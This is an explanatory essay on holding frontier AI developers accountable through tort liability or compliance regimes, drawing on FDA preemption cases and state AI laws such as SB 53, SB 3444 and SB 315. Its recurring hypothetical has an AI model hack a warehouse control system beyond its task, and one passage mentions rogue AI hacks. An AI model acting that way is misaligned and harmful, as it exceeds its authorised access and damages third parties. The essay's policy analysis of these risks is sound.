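# Accountability for frontier AI developers: liability for harm or compliance with audits

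## Two ways to hold an AI developer to account

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. They can also do damage by breaking into computer systems or helping somebody build a weapon. Courts and legislatures are working out who should pay when that happens and what developers must do beforehand. Developers hold most of the knowledge about their models' dangers, and much of it comes from tests they run or pay for. A rule that punishes harm or rewards good procedure therefore also changes what a developer gains by testing honestly.

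In a hypothetical accident, a wholesaler tells an AI model to get its goods to the front of the queue at a cold-storage warehouse. The model breaks into the warehouse's control system, rewrites the schedule, and accidentally turns off the refrigeration overnight. Vaccines worth $60 million spoil. Before releasing the model, the developer had published a safety plan, spent two weeks testing whether the model could hack, and obtained a clean report from an outside evaluator.

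A court could start from the vaccines and ask whether the developer's model caused this loss and how large the loss is. A regulator could start from the developer's files and check whether it published the required plan and ran the tests it promised there. The two may reach different conclusions, because a developer may do everything on the regulator's list and still cause the loss, or skip half the list and go years without an accident.

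Outcome-anchored accountability bases the consequences for a developer on harm that has occurred, as with damages after an accident. Compliance-anchored accountability bases them on whether the developer followed set procedures or passed an audit, regardless of whether harm occurs. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, draws a similar contrast between the "stick" of lawsuits and the "carrot" of immunity for companies that accept audits and disclose their practices. Haykel's "net", a fund that compensates victims without deciding who was at fault, does not by itself hold the developer to account.

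### From strict liability to published plans

Few real rules rely only on liability for harm or only on compliance with audits. Tort law, the mostly judge-made law under which injured people sue for compensation, already spans much of the range between the two.

Strict liability is closest to the outcome anchor. Whoever causes harm pays for it, however careful they were, so the warehouse would not have to prove anything about the developer's testing. American courts apply this rule to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives or keeping wild animals. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) says that releasing a frontier model could conceivably be added to the list, though courts are reluctant to expand it.

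Under negligence, a developer that causes harm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so its procedures matter too. The warehouse's lawyers would argue about whether the two weeks of hacking tests were long enough and whether the developer acted on the results. To decide, courts look at expert opinion, industry custom and safety statutes. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, breaking a relevant safety statute is strong and sometimes conclusive evidence of negligence, while obeying the regulations is usually "necessary, but not sufficient" to avoid liability.

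According to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. One gap is that negligence law protects people against purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. If the model had tricked the warehouse out of $60 million but left the vaccines refrigerated, the warehouse might recover nothing from the developer.

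Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers answer for defective products. It mixes strict tests with others that resemble negligence, and the mixture varies by state, though people often call it all strict. No state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. Ramakrishnan points out that even if AI models count as products, product liability would not cover harm from a model that the developer only uses internally, or that a thief steals, because nobody sold anything.

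A developer that loses any of these suits owes compensatory damages, which repay the victim's loss, in this case $60 million for the vaccines. A court can add punitive damages if the conduct was far worse than ordinary carelessness, for example if the developer had seen the model shut down refrigeration in a test and released it anyway.

Legislatures can make compliance matter in a lawsuit by giving a developer legal credit for its procedures, such as for the outside evaluator's clean report. A safe harbor would protect the developer from the warehouse's claim once it met the statute's conditions. It may be an affirmative defense, which the developer has to prove but which defeats the claim even if everything the warehouse says is true. Under a rebuttable presumption, which is weaker, the court would assume that the developer took reasonable care, but the warehouse could still win by proving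 otherwise, for example by showing that the evaluator never looked at industrial controls. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favors a full safe harbor against tort claims over users' misuse of a model, as the best way to get companies to join a private oversight scheme. It also considers a version in which the protection shrinks to a presumption, or disappears, above a set threshold.

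At the compliance anchor, the state fines a developer for failing to publish a safety plan or report an incident, whether or not an accident has occurred. A developer that has done both owes the state nothing if the vaccines spoil.

### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

Economists compared liability with regulation long before frontier AI existed. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983; published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) lists four factors that determine which controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

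The argument starts from a case in which liability works perfectly. In *liability for accidents* (Shavell 2008), an injurer spends *x* on care, and an accident that does harm *h* happens with probability *p(x)*. Society does best when the cost of care plus the expected harm, *x + p(x)h*, is as small as possible. The following figures for the warehouse accident are invented.

| Spending on care | Chance of the accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
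|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | $6.0 million | $6.0 million |
| $1 million | 4% | $2.4 million | $3.4 million |
| $3 million | 2% | $1.2 million | $4.2 million |

Spending $1 million on care is best. Under strict liability the developer bears the total cost, so it chooses $1 million. Under negligence, if courts set the standard of care at $1 million, it chooses the same amount because doing so spares it all liability. A court applying strict liability needs only to observe the harm, while a court applying negligence must also work out the right level of care and find out what the developer did. Negligence also leads to more releases. The developer's expected cost per release is $3.4 million under strict liability but $1 million under negligence, so under negligence it will release some models whose benefits do not cover the full risk.

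Liability has an advantage over regulation when companies know more about their risks than the regulator does. A regulator that cannot tell one company's risk from another's has to set a uniform standard. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) finds that the best such standard suits a company of average risk, so it is too strict for safer companies and too lax for more dangerous ones. Liability instead lets each company decide how much care to take based on what it knows about its own risk. Frontier developers have more and earlier information about their models than any regulator, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds that some of it would be hard to pass on even if the law required them to share it. But Shavell also considers a regulator that knows something the companies do not, in which case regulation can correct for a risk they underestimate.

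Limits on a developer's ability to pay, however, weaken the case for liability, at least for the largest harms. A company that spends billions of dollars a year on computing can pay for $60 million of vaccines, but it could not pay for a catastrophe that killed thousands of people. Because it cannot pay more in damages than it owns, the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to guard against losses beyond that amount. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

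A frontier developer might also never be sued. The warehouse's managers may see only a refrigeration failure and never learn that a model caused it. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a thief who uses an AI system to steal a victim's bank login. The victim may never find out that AI was involved, let alone which system. Several companies may also stand between the developer and the harm, each able to blame the others.

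In the table's example, if only one accident in four leads to a successful claim, strict liability exposes the developer to an average of $15 million per accident instead of $60 million. Spending nothing on care then costs it $1.5 million in expectation, while spending $1 million on care costs it $1.6 million in all, so it spends nothing. Under negligence the developer still has reason to take care, because spending $1 million removes the whole expected liability of $1.5 million. Shavell's remedy is to divide the damages by the chance of having to pay them. If that chance is one in four, damages rise to $240 million. This is the main economic argument for damages above the victim's loss.

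Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because courts and lawyers cost nothing until somebody suffers harm, whereas regulators have to supervise everyone all the time. That advantage is probably small here, because only a handful of companies develop frontier models and need supervision, and lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that administration costs a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

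In Shavell's model, the best policy is generally to use both regulation and liability. Regulation sets a minimum standard, liability pushes the riskier companies to exceed it, and the minimum can be lower than it would be under regulation alone. The exception is when suits are very unlikely or companies' assets are very small compared with the harm, because liability then adds nothing. This reasoning supports using both tools for the warehouse accident and mostly regulation for a catastrophe. Van der Merwe and colleagues take a similar position. They would probably choose regulation if they had to pick one, but they want tort law as a stopgap until regulation arrives and as a supplement afterwards.

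The basic model assumes that each company knows how much harm it might do, which fits frontier AI badly. A frontier developer does not know this until it tests its model, and it decides how hard to test. Ramakrishnan thinks the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating risks and disclosing what they find. That would be a problem in any industry, but especially in this one because, as the article stresses, society relies on the developers themselves to discover dangers that nobody yet understands well.

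### Safety evaluations and where flattery enters

A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, whether it tends to, and how well its safeguards hold. To test for hacking, evaluators might build a practice network, give the model tools and a target, run it many times, and compare its success rate with a limit they fixed beforehand. Success proves that the model has the ability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the evaluators may have given it poor tools and too little time.

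Truthful evaluation means looking hard for a model's dangers and reporting what turns up. Flattering evaluation makes the model look safer than it is, and it can enter at four points:

- **Choice of test.** The developer tries its model on office networks, where it does badly, and never on industrial controls like the warehouse's.
- **Effort.** The evaluators allow ten attempts where a thousand would have found a way in.
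- **Reporting.** The developer publishes an average across all the practice networks and leaves out the one that the model took over.
- **Choice of evaluator.** The developer hires a firm that tends to find little, or stops giving access to one that found too much.

No one has to lie at any of these points. A short test can produce a perfectly accurate report of a short test.

Ramakrishnan observes that the independent organizations that test frontier models depend on developers to give them access voluntarily, and so have a strong reason not to upset them. Former employees of the developers founded many of these organizations and largely staff them. Ramakrishnan supposes that many of these people still hold shares or options in their old companies. This is an inference, but the dependence on access would be a problem even if it were wrong.

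Both approaches can encourage developers to make their models look safer than they are. Under liability, if the developer's hacking tests had shown the model shutting down refrigeration, the warehouse's lawyers would want that record more than any other evidence, and a developer that foresees this may prefer not to run the test. Liability also gives the developer a reason to test, since a danger it fails to find may later cost it $60 million. A compliance rule removes some of the fear of bad results if it protects developers that test and disclose. But if a certificate also ends lawsuits, developers have a strong financial reason to seek a lenient evaluator.

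Ramakrishnan suggests several ways for legislatures to increase liability when developers fail to investigate their risks. A developer that caused harm could owe extra damages if it had not taken reasonable measures to discover the harm, or had not employed credible independent evaluators. Its directors could be personally liable for the same failure after certain catastrophes. These rules still hold developers to account for outcomes, because they apply only after someone suffers harm, but they make the extent of liability depend on the developer's procedures. Ramakrishnan doubts that they would be enough and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their risks, with independent parties checking that they do.

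### The present law in the United States

American law has so far taken a modest step in that direction. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, follow and publish a plan, called a frontier AI framework, for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks, help with weapons and loss of control over a model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if harm is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips'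 *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* (2025). The attorney general can seek civil penalties from developers that do not comply.

SB 53 is therefore close to the compliance anchor, though developers write much of what they must comply with. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends this design, in which companies, which hold much of the expertise, choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check the claims. Critics say California could have had a stronger law. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, and Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against it. SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack, which Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't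 cover the first rogue AI hacks*, counts among the first hacks by rogue AI. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, calls that a mistake. California has since passed other laws that set standards for independent audits of AI.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law, partly by defining large developers by revenue instead of computing power. Developers will have to publish and follow frameworks, and disclose incidents within 72 hours. The state enforces the Act. Injured people have no right to sue under it, as the insurance publisher IRMI notes. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law based on frameworks and incident reports.

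Ordinary tort law applies alongside these statutes. If the vaccine warehouse stood in California, its owner would collect nothing from a penalty under SB 53 and would have to sue, most likely for negligence. Another California statute bars the developer from arguing as a defense that the model acted autonomously. The owner's lawyers could try to use any breach of SB 53 as evidence of carelessness. If there was no breach, the developer's published plan and two weeks of tests would help it in front of a jury but would not end the case.

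## Drug and device approval as a defense to lawsuits

Under section 16 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, published by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, compliance with a safety statute helps a defendant but does not clear it. This is because legislatures usually write safety rules as minimums and cannot foresee every situation in which a careful company would do more. Violations count for more than compliance. Under section 14, breaking a safety statute without an excuse is negligence in itself if the statute aims to prevent that kind of accident and protect that kind of victim.

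American law on medical products partly departs from the rule on compliance. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews new drugs and the riskiest devices before anyone may sell them, so it closely resembles a regulator that would approve AI models before release. FDA approval blocks most lawsuits over those devices but not over most brand-name drugs.

### Medical devices

Most tort law is state law, and under the Constitution federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, a rule called preemption. In 1976, after more than 500 lawsuits over the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device linked to serious infections and several deaths, Congress passed a law that put medical devices under federal oversight. The law also forbids states to set safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Courts had to decide whether a jury's verdict counts as such a requirement.

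Whether a device maker could use FDA authorization as a defense came to depend on how closely the agency had examined the device. For premarket approval, the FDA weighs a device's benefits against its dangers and spends an average of 1,200 hours on each application. Most devices go through a shorter review, known as 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already exempt from approval. In 2005, according to the U.S. Supreme Court, the FDA authorized 3,148 devices through 510(k) and gave premarket approval to 32.

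Lora Lohr, the plaintiff in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), needed emergency surgery when her pacemaker failed. She blamed a defective lead, the wire that connects the pacemaker to the heart. The Court let her suit go ahead. Medtronic had sold the pacemaker through the 510(k) route, in which the FDA compared it with older ones but never formally reviewed its safety. The FDA had therefore set no safety requirement for the device that a verdict could contradict.

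The Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). A Medtronic balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery, and he needed life support and an emergency bypass. His doctor had inflated it to 10 atmospheres, although the label gave a limit of 8 and advised against using it in arteries like his. This catheter had premarket approval. Eight of the nine justices held that the approval barred Riegel's claims of negligence and strict liability, regardless of their merit. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a jury sees the harm from a dangerous design but not its benefits, because the patients it helped are not in court.

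Patients can still sue if a manufacturer broke the FDA's rules for a device, since such a suit adds nothing to the federal requirements. A manufacturer that departs from the approved design can therefore lose its protection.

### Prescription drugs

Drug approval is at least as rigorous as device approval, as Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg pointed out in her dissent in *Riegel*. Yet approval did not protect the manufacturer from liability in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine went to a clinic with a migraine and received an injection of Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and surgeons amputated her forearm. The FDA-approved label warned of this danger but did not prohibit the injection method the clinic had used. A jury found the warning inadequate, and Levine won more than $6 million. The Supreme Court upheld the judgment by six votes to three.

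Congress had not written a preemption clause for prescription drugs, so Wyeth had to argue that the verdict conflicted with federal law. It said it could not change a label the FDA had approved, but FDA rules let a company strengthen a warning first and seek approval afterwards. To win on this argument, Wyeth would have needed clear evidence that the agency would have rejected the stronger warning. Makers of generic drugs, who have to copy the brand-name label, won protection from similar suits in 2011.

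Drug companies are easier to sue than device makers because of the statute's wording and their power to change their own warnings, not because the FDA reviews drugs less carefully. That power also affects a company's incentive to look for dangers after approval. A brand-name manufacturer that learns of a new danger but doesn't update its label risks a lawsuit from the next patient its drug injures. A device maker faces less risk, although Ginsburg noted that *Riegel* did not settle what happens when evidence of a defect emerges only after approval.

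### Michigan's immunity and the fraud exception

Michigan gave drug companies a far stronger defense than federal law did. A 1995 statute made a company immune from product liability if the FDA had approved its drug and the drug and its label matched that approval when they left the company's control. According to the Michigan Legislature's *Drug Liability Exemption; Eliminate* (2024), no other state gave drug manufacturers such a blanket defense.

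The immunity had two main exceptions. A company lost it if it bribed an FDA official, or if it intentionally withheld or misrepresented information that would have led the agency to reject or withdraw the drug. Sullivan (2019), writing on a blog for defense lawyers, describes a suit that accused a company of breaking FDA rules on safety information about drugs already on sale. The court found that this was not enough to remove the immunity.

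The statute also stopped the state from recovering its own money. Michigan's attorney general sued Merck for $20 million, alleging that it had misled the state's Medicaid program about the safety of the painkiller Vioxx, which raised the risk of heart attack and stroke. An appeals court threw out the case in 2011 because the FDA had approved the drug. Michigan patients also got nothing from a settlement worth hundreds of millions of dollars over the antipsychotic Risperdal, which had caused some men to grow breasts.

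The exception for deceiving the FDA should have given companies a reason to be honest with the agency, but a case about bone screws made the exception hard to use. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), a manufacturer and its consultant had told the FDA that the screws were for arm and leg bones. Patients alleged that this was a lie to get the screws cleared, and that the two intended them for the spine. The U.S. Supreme Court held that federal law preempted these claims because policing fraud on the FDA is the agency's job. It also worried that companies afraid of juries would send the FDA far more documents than it needed.

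Michigan's patients were suing over their injuries and needed to prove the fraud only to get past the immunity. Federal appeals courts disagreed about whether *Buckman* barred them from doing so. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, held in 2004 that they could use the exception only if the FDA itself had found fraud. The Second Circuit, in New York, let patients prove the fraud themselves. The Supreme Court took up the question in *Warner-Lambert v. Kent* (2008), where the Justice Department argued that private parties have no right to enforce the federal drug act. The justices split four to four, which left the disagreement unresolved.

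Requiring an FDA finding is a serious obstacle because the agency may never discover that a company deceived it. Witnesses also told Michigan's legislators that the government hesitates to pursue such cases, since a conviction would bar the manufacturer from selling to Medicare and Medicaid. *Buckman* may also protect companies that fail to report injuries. Bexis (2025), another defense-side writer, argues that it rules out most suits over failure to report adverse events (injuries and malfunctions that may involve a product) to the FDA.

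Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed the repeal of the immunity in December 2023, and the repeal took effect on February 13, 2024. Opponents had proposed replacing the immunity with a rebuttable presumption that an approved drug is safe. Faegre Drinker's *Michigan Repeals Pharma Immunity Provision* reports that the law still contains a rebuttable presumption of non-liability, along with caps on some damages.

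### Evidence on safety and reporting

The most direct evidence on safety comes from devices that lost a compliance defense. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) studied types of device, such as ventilator tubing, that the FDA moved from its middle risk class to its lowest in the late 1990s. Their makers no longer needed clearance for new products, but they lost the legal protection that clearance had often given them. Hospitalizations linked to these devices fell by 61–71% relative to those linked to similar devices already in the lowest class. Deaths appeared to fall too, though from a base of only 0.2 a year per type of device.

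Regulation became lighter at the same time as liability increased, so the drop might have come from the lighter regulation instead. Rogers tests this with a 2015 reclassification that exempted more than 200 types of device from the clearance requirement but left their makers' exposure to lawsuits about the same. Safety did not measurably change. In the 1990s, large companies also improved more than small ones, which is consistent with the judgment-proof problem, in which a small company can escape a large award through bankruptcy.

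Fewer reported injuries could reflect less reporting rather than fewer injuries, and the FDA's database was expanding in the late 1990s. But serious events reported by people other than manufacturers also fell. Product recalls, which are harder to conceal, eventually dropped to about half the comparison group's level.

The result is good evidence that a compliance defense can weaken the incentive to make products safer. It is weaker evidence about new technology, because these devices were old and the ways they fail were well known. Rogers estimates that moving a device to the lowest class reduces the share of serious events only once that type of device is about 63 years old.

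*Riegel* allows a test of the opposite change, because it strengthened a defense. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020 and found that, after the ruling, lawsuits over devices with premarket approval fell relative to those over high-risk 510(k) devices. Companies seem to have noticed, since *Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael, 2020) found that approvals then rose more in high-risk product categories than in low-risk ones. This doesn't necessarily mean more harm, because some high-risk devices may save lives that safer products could not.

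Galasso and Luo also found that devices introduced during or after litigation had fewer serious adverse events, and that a smaller share of their adverse events were serious. They had no data on how often doctors used each device, so they could not calculate the risk per patient. But a company under suit was about 40% less likely to submit a new device in the affected category while the litigation lasted, typically about seven years. This may be because lawyers can use a safer redesign as evidence that the original was defective.

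Their findings on adverse-event reports are more relevant to truthful reporting. From 1999 to 2019, the FDA let some manufacturers file summary reports, and it kept the 5.8 million it received out of its public database. More public reports about a device made a lawsuit more likely, but more hidden reports did not. A manufacturer could therefore gain by keeping adverse events out of public view, although Galasso and Luo found no sign that companies used the program to hide their most serious events. None of the three studies measures whether companies tested less thoroughly, or told the FDA less, once approval protected them from lawsuits.

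### Expert regulators and their limits

Supporters of a strong approval defense trust specialists more than juries to judge safety. The Federalist Society's *State-Level Protection for Good-Faith Pharmaceutical Manufacturers* (2006) defended Michigan's statute on the ground that the FDA, not judges or juries, should decide whether a drug is safe. The other main argument is that a company selling one product nationwide would otherwise face a different standard in each state, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) explains. The company could satisfy the regulator and still lose in court. A frontier AI developer that releases one model nationwide could make the same complaint.

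Critics reply that the regulator's expertise is limited by the information it has. Drug companies run the animal and human trials themselves, and the FDA reviews the results. Its decision also depends on what was known at the time. Ginsburg quoted a former chief counsel of the FDA, who wrote that even the most thorough review of a critical device may fail to identify potential problems.

A company sometimes learns of a problem long before the regulator acts. Guidant, which made implanted heart devices, recalled one product three years after learning of its defect. By then the product had failed dozens of times, and at least two patients had died. Lawsuits can reveal such information, and witnesses in Michigan argued that lawsuits help the FDA decide whether to withdraw a drug.

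The case for deferring to experts is strongest when the regulator has seen everything the company knows. It is weaker if the defense still applies when a company conceals information, because the company can then benefit from keeping the regulator ignorant. Limiting the defense to dangers the company disclosed would avoid this problem, but *Buckman* shows that who is allowed to prove the concealment also matters.

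### AI laws that refer to the NIST framework

Some states have written compliance defenses into AI laws even though no agency approves models before release. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes safe harbors for companies that follow practices like the AI Risk Management Framework. This framework is voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, on finding, measuring and managing risks, and it contains no pass-fail test for models.

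Texas passed its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act in 2025, effective January 1, 2026. The act forbids a few practices, such as developing a system with the intent to encourage self-harm. As enacted, it gives a defense to a company that discovers its own violation through red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A company that substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI, or a similar framework, has the same defense for violations it finds through internal review. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, so the defense would not stop a negligence suit like the vaccine warehouse's.

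Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, dealt with discrimination by systems that help make important decisions about people, such as hiring. It offered a defense to a company that found and fixed a violation and otherwise followed the NIST framework or an equivalent. The legislature postponed the act's effective date in 2025.

Both laws gave companies a reason to look for their own violations. Neither required anything like the FDA's 1,200 hours of review, since a company could adopt the framework without any outside body judging its system safe. Under the reasoning in *Lohr*, such adoption would be a poor basis for blocking injured people's lawsuits. California's SB 813 proposed that private verifiers certify developers before they could claim a defense.

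## Illinois SB 3444: immunity in exchange for published safety reports

In 2026, Illinois legislators considered a much stronger defense than the ones in Texas and Colorado. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) would have freed frontier developers from liability for some of the worst harms their models could cause, in return for publishing a safety protocol and a report on each model. Unlike California's SB 813, the bill did not require a certificate from an outside body.

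The immunity covered "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. It applied only if the harm happened because the model helped somebody create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or because it acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

The $60 million vaccine accident is too small to qualify for immunity, so the warehouse could sue as usual. But if the same model, acting on its own, broke into cold-storage warehouses across the country and spoiled $2 billion worth of vaccines, the developer could claim immunity. A company might therefore pay in full for a $900 million loss and owe nothing for a $1.1 billion one.

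The $1 billion threshold is far too low to be justified by the judgment-proof problem, though that problem might justify a limit on very large claims. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* noted in May 2026 that Anthropic had reportedly agreed to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $900 billion. A company that size could pay for the vaccines, and the prospect of paying would still give it a reason to be careful.

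### The conditions for immunity

To qualify, the developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness means, roughly, knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway. Ordinary carelessness would not disqualify a developer, so the bill would have blocked negligence suits, the only tort claims that Ramakrishnan thinks clearly apply to AI developers today. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, called this requirement a very low bar (Munis 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Lior said that for highly dangerous activities the law does not typically consider the company's state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove where AI is involved.

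This condition also affects testing, because a developer that looks hard for a danger, finds it and releases the model is easier to call reckless than one that never looked.

To qualify for immunity, the developer also had to publish a safety and security protocol and follow it until the model's release. The protocol had to give a "high-level summary" of seven matters, including the developer's tests, risk thresholds, safeguards and cybersecurity. The bill set no minimum standard for any of them. A developer had to describe "whether and how" it would use outside evaluators, so it could comply by stating that it would use none. For each risk threshold, the developer only had to illustrate what it might do if a model crossed that threshold.

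The duty to follow the protocol is the most demanding part of the bill, because a court could compare what the developer promised with what it did. But the developer writes the promises, and vague or modest ones are easier to keep.

When it releases the model, the developer must publish a transparency report that summarizes the results of its assessments and the steps it took to address any risks. It may redact both documents to protect security, trade secrets and "proprietary information". The bill does not expressly require the report to be accurate or complete, though a court might decide that a report omitting the most important result does not summarize the results.

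A developer could skip the protocol and the report if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference in capabilities or risks between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. The exemption is strange for a safety law because one purpose of testing a new model is to find differences that nobody foresaw.

Developers that already had a similar protocol could comply in two other ways. They could agree to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the European Union's AI Act, or they could sign an agreement giving a federal agency access to their models for research and evaluation. The agency agreement could have led to outside testing, but immunity did not depend on the agency finishing a test or being satisfied with the result.

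A developer that took the federal route had to certify to the state's attorney general that it had signed such an agreement. The bill prohibited false statements only in that certificate, so a developer that lied about its model's ability to hack would not violate it.

### A weak test and a missing result

The developer in the $2 billion accident could have promised to let its model attack a practice office network ten times. It could then have run the ten attempts and accurately reported that the model failed each time, without ever testing whether the model could attack industrial controls.

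This developer would very probably keep its immunity because it published a protocol, followed it and told the truth. In a negligence suit, the warehouses' lawyers could argue that a careful company would have run more attempts on more kinds of network. Under SB 3444, that argument would not help them unless they could show that the developer knew the test was inadequate and ignored the danger.

As a hypothetical example, if the chance of the accident is 1 in 200, the expected harm is $10 million. If another $3 million of testing would halve that chance, the testing is worth paying for, because it prevents $5 million of expected harm. A developer under strict liability would pay for it, but one that expects immunity would save $3 million by skipping it, because it would owe nothing for the accident either way.

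A different developer might test industrial controls, find that its model shut down the refrigeration in 3 of 200 attempts, leave this out of its report, and release the model. The warehouses would then have two good arguments against immunity: the report did not summarize the results, and releasing the model with that knowledge was reckless.

But they would first have to find out about the three attempts. SB 3444 did not provide for an auditor, protect employees who reported problems, or give the state power to inspect test records. The developer could also ask a court to dismiss the case before the warehouses' lawyers saw its files. If the omission came to light, the developer would lose its immunity and face the same damages as without the bill. The bill added no penalty for the omission itself, so the developer could gain a great deal by hiding the result at little extra risk.

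Michigan's old immunity for drug companies had an exception for a company that deceived the FDA. SB 3444 had no such exception, and usually no agency would have reviewed the evidence.

### The federal RISE Act

A federal bill from the previous year offered a narrower exchange with better protection against lying. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, which would have made developers immune from civil liability for an AI product's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used the product to serve a client. An injured client could still sue the professional. Lummis denied that this was blanket immunity in a statement reported by PYMNTS, and said that professionals are ultimately responsible for their advice and decisions.

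The developer had to publish a model card and a model specification before release and keep both up to date. The model card describes the product's training data, evaluations, performance, limitations and safeguards. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior, including hidden prompts and the guidance for people who rate its answers during training. The developer also had to tell professionals clearly about known limitations and ways the product fails.

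Unlike SB 3444, the RISE Act set a quality standard for evaluations by requiring a developer's model card to be at least as rigorous as those of its industry peers. This would catch a developer that tested much less than its competitors, but not inadequate testing across the whole industry. The RISE Act was also stricter about secrecy. A developer could redact only the specification, could do so only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and had to provide a written justification.

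The RISE Act dealt much better with hidden test results than with weak testing. If a developer tested a drug-dose calculator only on adults' records and said so in the documentation, a doctor would at least know not to rely on it for a child. The developer would probably be immune if its competitors' testing was no better. If the developer had found that the calculator got children's doses wrong and left that out, it would have failed to describe a known limitation. The immunity did not cover recklessness or willful misconduct, and clients could still bring state-law claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

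The bill also gave developers a reason not to look too closely for new problems after release, because the deadline for updating their documents started only when they discovered one. A developer that discovered a serious new way for its product to fail had 30 days to make the update. If it missed the deadline and the delay caused an injury, it lost its immunity for that injury.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who advised on the bill, thought it did not go far enough. He argued that the public deserves to know what goals and instructions companies give to powerful AI systems, and objected that a company with something embarrassing to hide could always choose liability over disclosure. The bill's text supports this objection, because it made disclosure only a condition of immunity and set no penalty for keeping the documents private.

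### OpenAI and Anthropic on the shield

OpenAI testified in favor of SB 3444 in April 2026. Its representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, argued against inconsistent state rules and called for a federal framework (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). A spokesperson said the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

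Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its relations with state and local governments, told Munis that a transparency law should hold developers accountable and not give them a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because it offered near-total protection in return for a very weak requirement.

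In May, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony, which Transformer obtained, that OpenAI did not support the shield. According to the testimony, OpenAI had backed SB 3444 because it contributed to a coordinated approach and a path toward national standards, and some people had mistaken the company's silence about the shield for support.

This explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill. SB 3444 did not require any developer to publish a protocol or report. It only made publication a condition of immunity, so without the shield the bill would have contained almost nothing to support. The bill's sponsor had also described it as "an initiative of OpenAI". Still, OpenAI's position did change, since it joined Anthropic in endorsing a stronger bill, SB 315. OpenAI told Transformer that getting legislation right was an iterative process.

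SB 3444 went no further. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page shows that the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026.

### The law Illinois enacted

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). He said in the Daily Herald that he signed it because the state should not let a handful of companies evade accountability and push the costs onto ordinary people. The bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, said in an Illinois Senate Democrats statement that safeguards should be in place before a preventable catastrophe happens.

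SB 315 follows the California and New York laws in most respects but adds a requirement for independent audits, which neither of those laws has, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a frontier AI framework from January 1, 2028. The audits start on that date or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

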